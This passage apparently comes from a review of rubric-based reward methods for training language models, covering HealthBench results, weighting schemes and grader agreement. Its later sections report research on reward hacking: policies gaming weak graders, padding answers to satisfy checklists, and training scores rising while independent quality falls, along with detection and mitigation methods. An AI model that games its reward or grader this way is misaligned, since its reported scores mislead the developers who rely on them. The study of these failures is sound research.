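A judge can miss an error because it makes the same factual mistake as the policy. Suppose a policy makes a false claim in 10 out of 100 answers. A judge that misses 20% of errors at random would approve about two of those 10 answers. If the judge makes the same mistake as the policy in eight of them, it would approve those eight and might also miss errors in the other two. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not catch the shared mistakes.

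The risk is greatest when the judge and the policy are the same model, as in Lee's dialogue experiment. People judged the policy's helpfulness and honesty together, without checking facts separately, so we can't tell from the 66% win rate whether shared errors became more common. In Sharma's experiments, the same model supplied the feedback and judged the result, so any error it consistently approved would go undetected. A different model, a search tool or a human expert could catch some of these errors, unless they make the same mistakes.

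### Principles and rubrics

Anthropic's principles resemble a rubric in that people write down a standard, a model applies it, and anyone can read and change it. By contrast, the standard behind tens of thousands of preference labels is hard to work out. For Sparrow, a chatbot described in 2022, DeepMind had also divided harmlessness into separate rules.

The principles were much less specific than a list of criteria for one task. Many of them asked for the less harmful or more ethical answer in slightly different words, and Bai and colleagues admitted choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way. The judge used one randomly selected principle for each comparison. Three of the 16 principles for comparing answers warned against preachy, overreactive or condescending ones, so that warning applied to fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. A rubric can give each criterion an explicit weight and apply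 all of them to every answer.

Constitutional AI also used principles to choose between two answers, then trained a reward model to predict those choices. The policy never received a score for meeting a particular principle. In this respect, rubric rewards are closer to Lee's direct scoring, with more detailed instructions.

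## How do rubric rewards work, and what have they achieved?

The criteria in a rubric reward are often specific to one question, so an answer about kidney stones is graded on different criteria from an answer about solubility. Training on these rewards has produced short stories that human readers preferred and has raised scores on some tests with known answers. Many of the reported gains are in medical advice, where success was measured with another rubric.

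Rubrics began as a way of testing models. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how researchers gradually gave graders more detailed instructions, until some tests had a separate list for every question. For HealthBench, a 2025 test, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model checks which criteria each answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same kind of checklist for training. They work at Scale AI, which supplied the raters for Ziegler's 2019 study.

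### Who writes the criteria

For the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics, giving OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o a question with a reference answer from an existing dataset and telling it to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to state exactly what to look for, so that a reader without expertise could check it. The model also labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. The researchers built about 20,000 rubrics for medicine and 20,000 for science, averaging 7.5 criteria each.

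The reference answers, which came from human experts or stronger models, substitute for expert supervision. One example asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is about 150, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has two essential criteria, one for the formula and one for the dose of about 150. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data.

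When the reference answer contains little, the model has to come up with more of the rubric itself. Another question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model still wrote seven criteria, including an important one that requires an explanation of immulcifiers. A policy trained on this rubric is rewarded for discussing a substance that doesn't exist.

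### From marks to a reward

The most transparent method is a weighted sum. The grader judges each criterion separately, giving c = 1 if the answer meets it and c = 0 if not. With k criteria and weights w,

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1. An answer that meets the first and third gets a reward of (5 + 2)/11, or about 0.64. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

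When scores are summed, an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting less important ones. With these weights, an answer that meets only the most important criterion earns 5/11, the same as one that misses it but meets the second and third.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues gave every essential criterion a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the marks by avoiding the mistake. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.2. An answer that did the arithmetic correctly and then recommended all 780 milliequivalents, five times the prudent dose, could still get 2.4 marks, or 46% of the maximum, for the formula, the steps and the patient's data. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid, but the scoring formula doesn't enforce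 this.

The other method lets the grader weigh the criteria itself. The grader reads the whole rubric alongside the answer and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. They call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A sensible grader could give the overdose answer a 2. But nobody can trace a low score to a particular criterion, and the prompt required the grader to give its rating without reasoning first.

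A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. With k = 1 and w = 1, the formula gives a reward equal to c, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, as in training on mathematics problems. The two are equivalent only in their arithmetic, because a program that compares two numbers makes far fewer mistakes than a model deciding whether a doctor's explanation is adequate.

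The policy is then trained with reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same question, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per question. Marking 7.5 criteria separately for each answer takes about 120 judgments per question, or about 2.4 million for one pass through 20,000 questions.

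### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For medicine, they tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded these answers too, this time against the physicians' criteria. For science, they used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives the scores from their 2025 preprint.

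| Model or reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 23.6% | 36.0% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall score, reference answer in view | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| General criteria, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Question-specific criteria by o3-mini, weighted sum | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Question-specific criteria by GPT-4o, weighted sum | 29.8% | 30.3% |
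| Question-specific criteria by o3-mini, overall score | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Question-specific criteria by GPT-4o, overall score | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The preprint reports relative improvements of up to 28% in medicine (7 percentage points) and 13% in science (4.5 points) over using an overall score without a rubric. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) published at the ICLR conference, the relative gains are up to 31% in medicine and 7% in science, the latter roughly half the preprint's figure.

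The comparison with an overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because the graders with rubrics also had information from the reference answers. When the grader without a rubric could see the reference answer too, the policy scored 31.6% on HealthBench, compared with 31.9% with rubrics. On GPQA Diamond, the best rubric result was about a point higher, but the standard deviation across four test runs was around 4 points for both.

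Paper Notes' *Rubrics as Rewards*, an unofficial summary of the conference version, shows rubric rewards beating the grader with the reference answer on HealthBench by 31.2% to 28.9%, a larger margin than in the preprint. It also lists a science score of 36.9% for the weighted sum, much higher than in the preprint. These figures need checking against the paper, because the summary also puts the overall score without a rubric at 25.5%, which would make the main gain 22%, not the 31% in the abstract.

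### What the rubric adds

Other runs in the preprint measure the effect of the rubric separately from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 4,000 of the remaining HealthBench conversations, using rubrics that various models had written without seeing a reference answer. These policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 23.9% for a policy trained on an overall score with no rubric. Letting o3-mini see reference answers when it wrote the rubrics raised the policy's score from 32.4% to 35.9%.

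Which model wrote the rubrics made surprisingly little difference. Training with rubrics from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the grader, led to a score of 32.7%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Writing down what a good answer should contain before grading therefore seems to help even without a stronger model or an expert. But HealthBench is also a set of checklists, so a policy trained to satisfy a checklist may just have learned to mention more of the things that checklists contain.

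A rubric's criteria mattered more than their weights. In a related comparison, policies trained on general criteria scored 29.0%, those trained only on each question's essential criteria scored 35.6%, and those trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Leaving out the weights or the pitfalls did not hurt performance. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to write useful pitfalls because it has to guess which mistakes another model will make.

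The policy fine-tuned to imitate expert answers did worst, scoring 20.4%, below even the policy trained on an overall score. But answers were graded against a checklist, and good expert answers don't necessarily mention everything on it, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as feedback.

Rubrics also helped a weaker grader. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did the grading, the policy scored 26.7% on HealthBench with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the scores were nearly equal, at 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without. Rubrics may help by supplying facts the grader lacks. For example, a small model may be unable to give the safe dose of bicarbonate, but it can check whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents if the rubric specifies that amount.

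Gunjal and colleagues describe this as better agreement with human preferences. They tested agreement directly on 3,027 expert-approved HealthBench answers, each paired with a version that a model had deliberately made worse. People screened the worsened versions, so the labels are probably correct. But recognizing a deliberately worsened answer is easier than choosing between two answers that were both meant to be good, which a grader has to do throughout training.

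### Checklists, reward models and learned rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human comparisons, so their study can't show whether rubrics beat RLHF. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) argues that they do. Gunjal and colleagues classify that work as preference tuning, in which a checklist helps decide which answers a model should learn to prefer. In their own method, *Rubrics as Rewards*, the checklist scores every new answer the policy writes. A result for one method may not hold for the other, because a policy that keeps writing new answers has more chances to find the grader's mistakes.

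Developers can also combine rubrics with preference data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (ICML 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write criteria and another to compare answers using them. Training favours criteria that lead the judge to the preferred answer. Because each model's task changes when the other improves, the method trains them alternately. The paper reports better results than its baselines on several benchmarks and better policies after training.

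Learning rubrics this way removes the need for reference answers, but it brings back the raters' mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers, the rubric writer will learn to propose a criterion that rewards confidence. A developer could remove a criterion that did so explicitly, but the same bias could also go unnoticed in a harmless-sounding one such as "gives a clear recommendation".

### Experts' criteria for search queries

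In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues used criteria drawn from human experts to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning (weight 0.35), keeping the names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A grader gives each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion.

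They wanted a graded reward because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a model succeeds on a question with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that all of them get the same pass-or-fail reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is about 43%, so a large share of the computation on hard questions is wasted. The waste was greater in practice. Before training, when the reward was based only on whether the search found the answer, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward. A finer measure of search results raised that share to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to as much as 44.6%.

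The researchers measured success by how often the top three search results included the answer.

| Reward | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The policy rewarded only on graded search results had plenty to learn from, but it did no better than leaving the questions unchanged. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the score by about 2 points at each of the three weights tested. The abstract's improvement of "up to 6%" is measured against the policy trained with a pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than leaving the questions unchanged.

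Bansal and colleagues say their method is for tasks like financial research, where nobody can check the result automatically. But they tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers, and used those answers to calculate the search part of the reward, which made up 55% to 85% of the total. The experiment therefore shows that expert criteria can improve a reward already based partly on known answers, but not what the criteria would achieve alone.

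### Stories that people preferred

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from human readers in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the same model graded the stories by comparing them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character, and each story's reward was the share of its rivals that it beat. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half of the total weight, with the rest shared among the earlier criteria.

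Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between the trained model's stories and the original model's, shown in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, which means any two of them agreed about 80% of the time on average. That is higher than the roughly 72% agreement among Stiennon's raters on pairs of summaries, so the preferences were not just noise.

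The training used no human preferences, reference stories or stronger model. It relied on the assumption, made by Leike and colleagues in 2018, that judging work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the model, before this training, write several stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that took no part in the training, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from.

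The annotators judged only the complete method, so the only evidence about which part of it helped comes from GPT-5.2's judgments. GPT-5.2 gave the complete method a 73.9% win rate against the original model, close to the annotators' 70.5%. Training in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the grader scores each story by itself, reached 57.5%. Switching from scores to comparisons, with all the criteria in use from the start, raised this to 69.6%. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that people are more consistent when they compare than when they score, and the same seems to be true of a small model judging fiction.

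Comparisons are expensive, though. Eight stories form 28 pairs, and with 13 criteria that makes 364 judgments for one prompt.

Comparisons also seem less necessary when the criteria are concrete. Motwani and colleagues applied the method to HealthBench with 13 general criteria and reported a 14.6% improvement, compared with 13.4% when they used scores instead of comparisons. A grader can decide whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but it is hard to judge whether a story has "a clear plot structure" without a second story to compare it with.

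General criteria had done poorly in Gunjal's experiments, but in Motwani's they did slightly better than question-specific ones, which gave an improvement of 13.5%. The two studies used different training methods and different lists of general criteria. Gunjal's list had only four broad items, such as being correct and being concise, while Motwani and colleagues drew theirs from HealthBench's own marking criteria. That makes Motwani's result less impressive as a measure of medical advice, because the policy trained on a summary of the test's marking scheme.

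### Better answers or better scores

Among soft tasks, short fiction has the strongest evidence that training with rubrics works, because people confirmed the improvement. That evidence covers only small models compared with themselves before training. The gains grew with model size, from a 54.6% win rate at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, and nobody has published a human test of the method on a leading model.

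In science, the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Gunjal's models were trained on open-ended questions and improved on multiple-choice ones, a gain that a grader's taste cannot explain. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar transfer. It derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which improved on GPQA and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. However, multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of an explanation's quality, which only a rubric can reward.

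Some developers use both verifiable and rubric rewards. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, one group found that using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Another group used rubrics in mathematics to penalize faulty steps behind a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues had needed a trained reward model to do this in 2022.

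The published gains in medical advice are measured by rubric scores. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, which makes them somewhat independent of the training rubrics, so a higher score probably means that answers contain more of what physicians wanted. But in Gunjal's study, as in Sharma's experiments with AI feedback, the same model graded the answers in both training and testing.

The highest of these scores comes from *RubricHub* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with its rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5. This score is also the hardest to take at face value, because such a small model is unlikely to know more medicine than GPT-5. It may have learned to present what it knows in the form that the criteria reward, which could still help patients if that form includes asking about symptoms or saying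 when to see a doctor. Physicians could test how much of the gain is real by comparing answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and marking every factual error.

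## Do rubric rewards meet the same limits?

Rubric rewards run into all three limits that held back earlier reward models. On single criteria, good graders agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with each other. In longer training runs, rubric scores kept rising after independent measures had peaked. Some policies also learned to meet the criteria with answers that other judges rated worse than the model's answers before training. This evidence is recent and comes from policies with at most 32 billion parameters, and language models judged almost all of the trained policies' answers.

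### How often graders agree with experts

HealthBench's developers had physicians mark answers against 34 general criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Two physicians usually marked each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) finds that these physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that approved everything would agree with them that often. Researchers therefore use macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on finding met and unmet criteria and averages the two. A grader that approved everything would get about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 got 0.709. In a random sample of 3,000 marks, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' marks and that physicians scored 0.681 against each other's.

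*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports similar results. Two physicians agreed with each other at 0.756, and the grader scored about 0.85 against labels that resolved the physicians' disagreements. But on 52 cases shared with the English test, graders scored 0.67 against physicians, who agreed with each other at 0.73. A good grader is therefore roughly as reliable as one physician, much as Stiennon's reward model roughly matched one trained rater in reliability.

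If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, the formulas for reward models give a maximum accuracy between 77.5% and 87%. Even a perfect grader would match a randomly chosen physician at most about 10 percentage points more often than a grader that approved everything.

Clearer criteria would probably not raise this ceiling much. Differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in physicians' strictness explained little of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a small part of the disagreement with any of these factors, and most of it depended on the particular case.

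Graders did somewhat better on another set of expert marks, about 3,200 each in medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the stronger graders scored between 0.79 and 0.81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-4o-mini was only slightly worse by these scores, but it was a much worse grader to train against.

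### Scores that kept rising

Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same rubrics with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini grading medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way.

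*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The researchers graded its answers every 20 steps with GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the training reward, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. In medicine, the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

A third study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on detailed medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's general criteria, which it had not trained on. Its score on these independent criteria fell from the start.

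| Study and subject | Grader in training | Independent measure | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Step 200 of 450 | Lost 25% of its gain |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | Step 350 of 450 | Held almost steady |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Stronger grader | About step 240 of 600 | From 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps |
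| Yang and colleagues, science | GPT-4o-mini | Stronger grader | About step 200 of 600 | From 67.5% to about 46% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Doubao-mini | General physician criteria | None | From 55.8% to 35.9% in 50 steps, then 23.8% |

The curves that rise and then fall look like the ones Gao and colleagues measured for reward models in 2022. The curves peaked after about two passes through the training questions in Mahmoud's study and after about half a pass in Yang's. Two results this different aren't enough to predict where another run would peak, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

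A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone cannot explain why its scores fall while the training grader's rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce the same pattern. This is less likely because, late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

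GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were almost all in the policy's favour. Late in Yang's medical run, it gave credit that Claude withheld on about 40% of criteria, and withheld credit that Claude gave on at most 3.1%. Such one-sided mistakes add up, and testing a grader on an untrained model's answers can miss mistakes that become common only after training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced the effect by giving extra reward for an irrelevant feature, and tracked the grader's ordinary score separately. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature and the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, so a run that shows no problem after 300 steps could still develop one later. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was already common in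 good answers.

### Why the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why mistakes about very good answers do the most damage. Suppose that the untrained policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After the ideal reweighting by exp(r/β), with β the strength of the KL penalty, the share of answers that come from the top tenth by reward is

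(exp(1/β) − exp(0.9/β)) / (exp(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1 this is 63%, and for β = 0.05 it is 86%. A reward that scores bad answers inaccurately then does little harm, because the policy rarely produces them. If the reward ranks the best answers in the wrong order, stronger optimization pushes the policy towards the wrong ones.

Rubrics have trouble here because good answers often get the same score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps of one run, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases. GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group, so the rubric provides no training signal when all the answers tie. Other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, may still separate them. A reward model can always score one answer slightly higher than another, though the ranking may be wrong.

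### Full marks for a poor answer

A policy can gain undeserved reward when the grader marks a criterion as met when it isn't. In Mahmoud's runs, graders typically gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for something the answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each kind.

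Even a grader that makes no mistakes can reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves something out. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever," and the rubric has five criteria: asking the baby's age, defining a fever, recommending fluids, warning against aspirin, and advising urgent medical help if the baby is under three months old. An answer could earn full marks by meeting all five and still bury the advice about urgent help under pages of home remedies and make a false claim about teething. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a trained policy answered the same message with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' general criteria for it, one of which required that the referral not be buried.

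To separate the rubric's omissions from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of models compare answers from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the stronger grader, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

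The instructions for judging without a rubric probably widened this gap. Under them, the panel had to pay special attention to false claims and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list containing several errors. Most doctors would agree with that preference, but a judge with more neutral instructions might have preferred the trained policy more often. The panel's members may also make the same mistakes. Each member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, yet their macro-F1 against experts was only about 0.80.

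Over the same run, the policy's HealthBench score rose from about 0.23 to 0.316, so answers can make real gains on physicians' criteria even when strong models rate them worse overall. Three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards an answer for containing something, compared with 90.2% in the training rubrics. During training, the policy met more of these criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%), but slightly fewer of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. These changes happened together, but the study did not rebalance the rubrics to test whether the imbalance caused the decline.

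### Adding up the marks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, where meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and graded them again. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

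They then trained policies on the same criteria but changed how they turned the marks into a reward. One version gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them. Another had the grader read the whole list and give one overall score. A method called ProRubric rewrote each group as a single requirement and specified a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel the marks for that requirement.

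| Training reward | General physician criteria | HealthBench's detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| Weighted sum | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| ProRubric | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| One overall score | 36.7% | 34.9% |

The weighted sum therefore accounts for a substantial part of the loss, but the policies trained in other ways still did much worse than the untrained model on the general criteria. The ProRubric policy's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because mentioning more things still raised the reward. The overall score, the simplest remedy, worked as well as any other. Removing ProRubric's failure conditions lowered its score on the general criteria by 2.3 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

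Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset gave 66.3% on the general criteria, better than the untrained model. It also beat the weighted sum on HealthBench's detailed criteria but did worse on medical exam questions. Fine-tuning on example answers came last in Gunjal's comparison, so how it compares with rubric training seems to depend heavily on the answers and the test.

The problem did not appear in writing, where two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy's work at least 98% of the time. This fits the human preferences for Motwani's stories. The science results depended almost entirely on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%. Without experts to settle the question, it's impossible to tell which judge was right.

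### Better graders and changing rubrics

A stronger grader helps most clearly with grading errors. In Mahmoud's medical runs, it reduced the loss in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. A stronger grader costs more to run, and it can't correct for what the rubric omits.

Yang and colleagues kept the weaker grader but left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick would not earn a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak score hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. The method mostly limits the decline after the peak, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain much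 less from it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did slightly worse than changing nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics better at telling very good answers apart. They showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same question and asked it to add or refine criteria that would distinguish them. Repeating this with a varied set of strong answers raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Its win rate against a stronger model on health questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. They also report less overoptimization in longer runs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench gain is the more independent result.

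These rubrics changed before training started. *RubricArmor* (2026) also proposes repairing rubrics in advance. Rewriting criteria during training would be closer to Anthropic's weekly updates of its reward models and could catch behaviors that appear only as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this as a next step but did not test it.

### Checks by program, penalties and stopping early

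Developers can also have a program do some of the marking instead of the grader. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. For a criterion with a known answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the policy's response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A grader marks only what a program can't check. If the response misses an essential criterion, the whole reward is zero.

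This method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than verifiable rewards alone, averaged over 15 tests. Runs lasted 1,000 steps, but the researchers reported the best saved version of each policy on those same tests, which would hide any later decline. The results show that rubrics can add something to verifiable rewards, but they are weaker evidence that verifiable rewards protect rubrics on soft tasks, because most of the tests had checkable answers. The grader's 95.0% accuracy on single criteria measures agreement with labels from other models.

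Simple restrictions on the policy did little to help. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them on the general criteria. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also prevented most of the learning.

Stopping early is cheaper, if a developer can tell when to stop. The training score doesn't show this, because with the weak grader it kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The signal can reveal that a policy has started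 to exploit its grader's mistakes, but because the panel applied the same rubric, the signal doesn't detect problems with qualities the rubric leaves out.

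## How far does the earlier record apply to graders that reason?

A grader today can write out its reasoning before it scores, use a reference answer hidden from the policy, and be replaced when a better model appears. In experiments so far, reasoning alone has not stopped policies from exploiting their graders. Extra information makes graders far more accurate, though the clearest measurements come from questions with known answers.

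### Reasoning and accuracy

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, does the same small amount of computation for every answer of a given length. A grader that reasons can redo a calculation or go through an argument line by line, and developers can ask it for several judgments and combine them.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a grader, built at DeepSeek from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It writes principles for judging the question, criticizes the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving the best answer the highest score. They also trained a scalar reward model from the same Gemma model. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the better answer, so guessing would score 50%. For the last column, the researchers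 added up the scores from 32 separate judgments.

| Comparisons | Scalar reward model | Reasoning grader | Reasoning grader, 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices made by people | 68.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness | 83.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| Harmlessness | 51.0% | 76.1% | 77.0% |

The scalar model did better than the reasoning grader on everything except harmlessness, where it was barely better than guessing. The paper reports a higher overall average for the reasoning grader, 69.9% against 68.6%, but its tables are inconsistent about the scalar model's RewardBench result. The listed score is 81.7%, while the category scores average 87.1%. If the category scores are right, both models average about 70% overall.

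More computation raised the grader's overall average somewhat, from 67.9% with one sampled judgment to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% when another scalar model filtered out the poor critiques. On tasks with checkable answers, 32 judgments added less than a point. If every judgment had an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 31 would be right about 87% of the time. The grader must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes each time, which repeating the judgment cannot correct.

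Scalar reward models have improved too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a recent one with 8 billion parameters that averages 83.2% on three benchmarks, while an older one with 20 billion averages 74.3%. Some of the progress since 2022 would have happened without graders that reason.

### Reasoning graders in training

Accuracy on fixed comparisons was already a poor guide to how well an RLHF reward model would train a policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness in training for rubric graders. It measures accuracy and, separately, how often a grader gives every answer in a group the same reward.

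*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up like Gao's. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it scores. The study trained smaller Qwen graders to predict the gold judge's scores, some scoring immediately and others reasoning first, and then used these graders to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. The table reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

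| Grader | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
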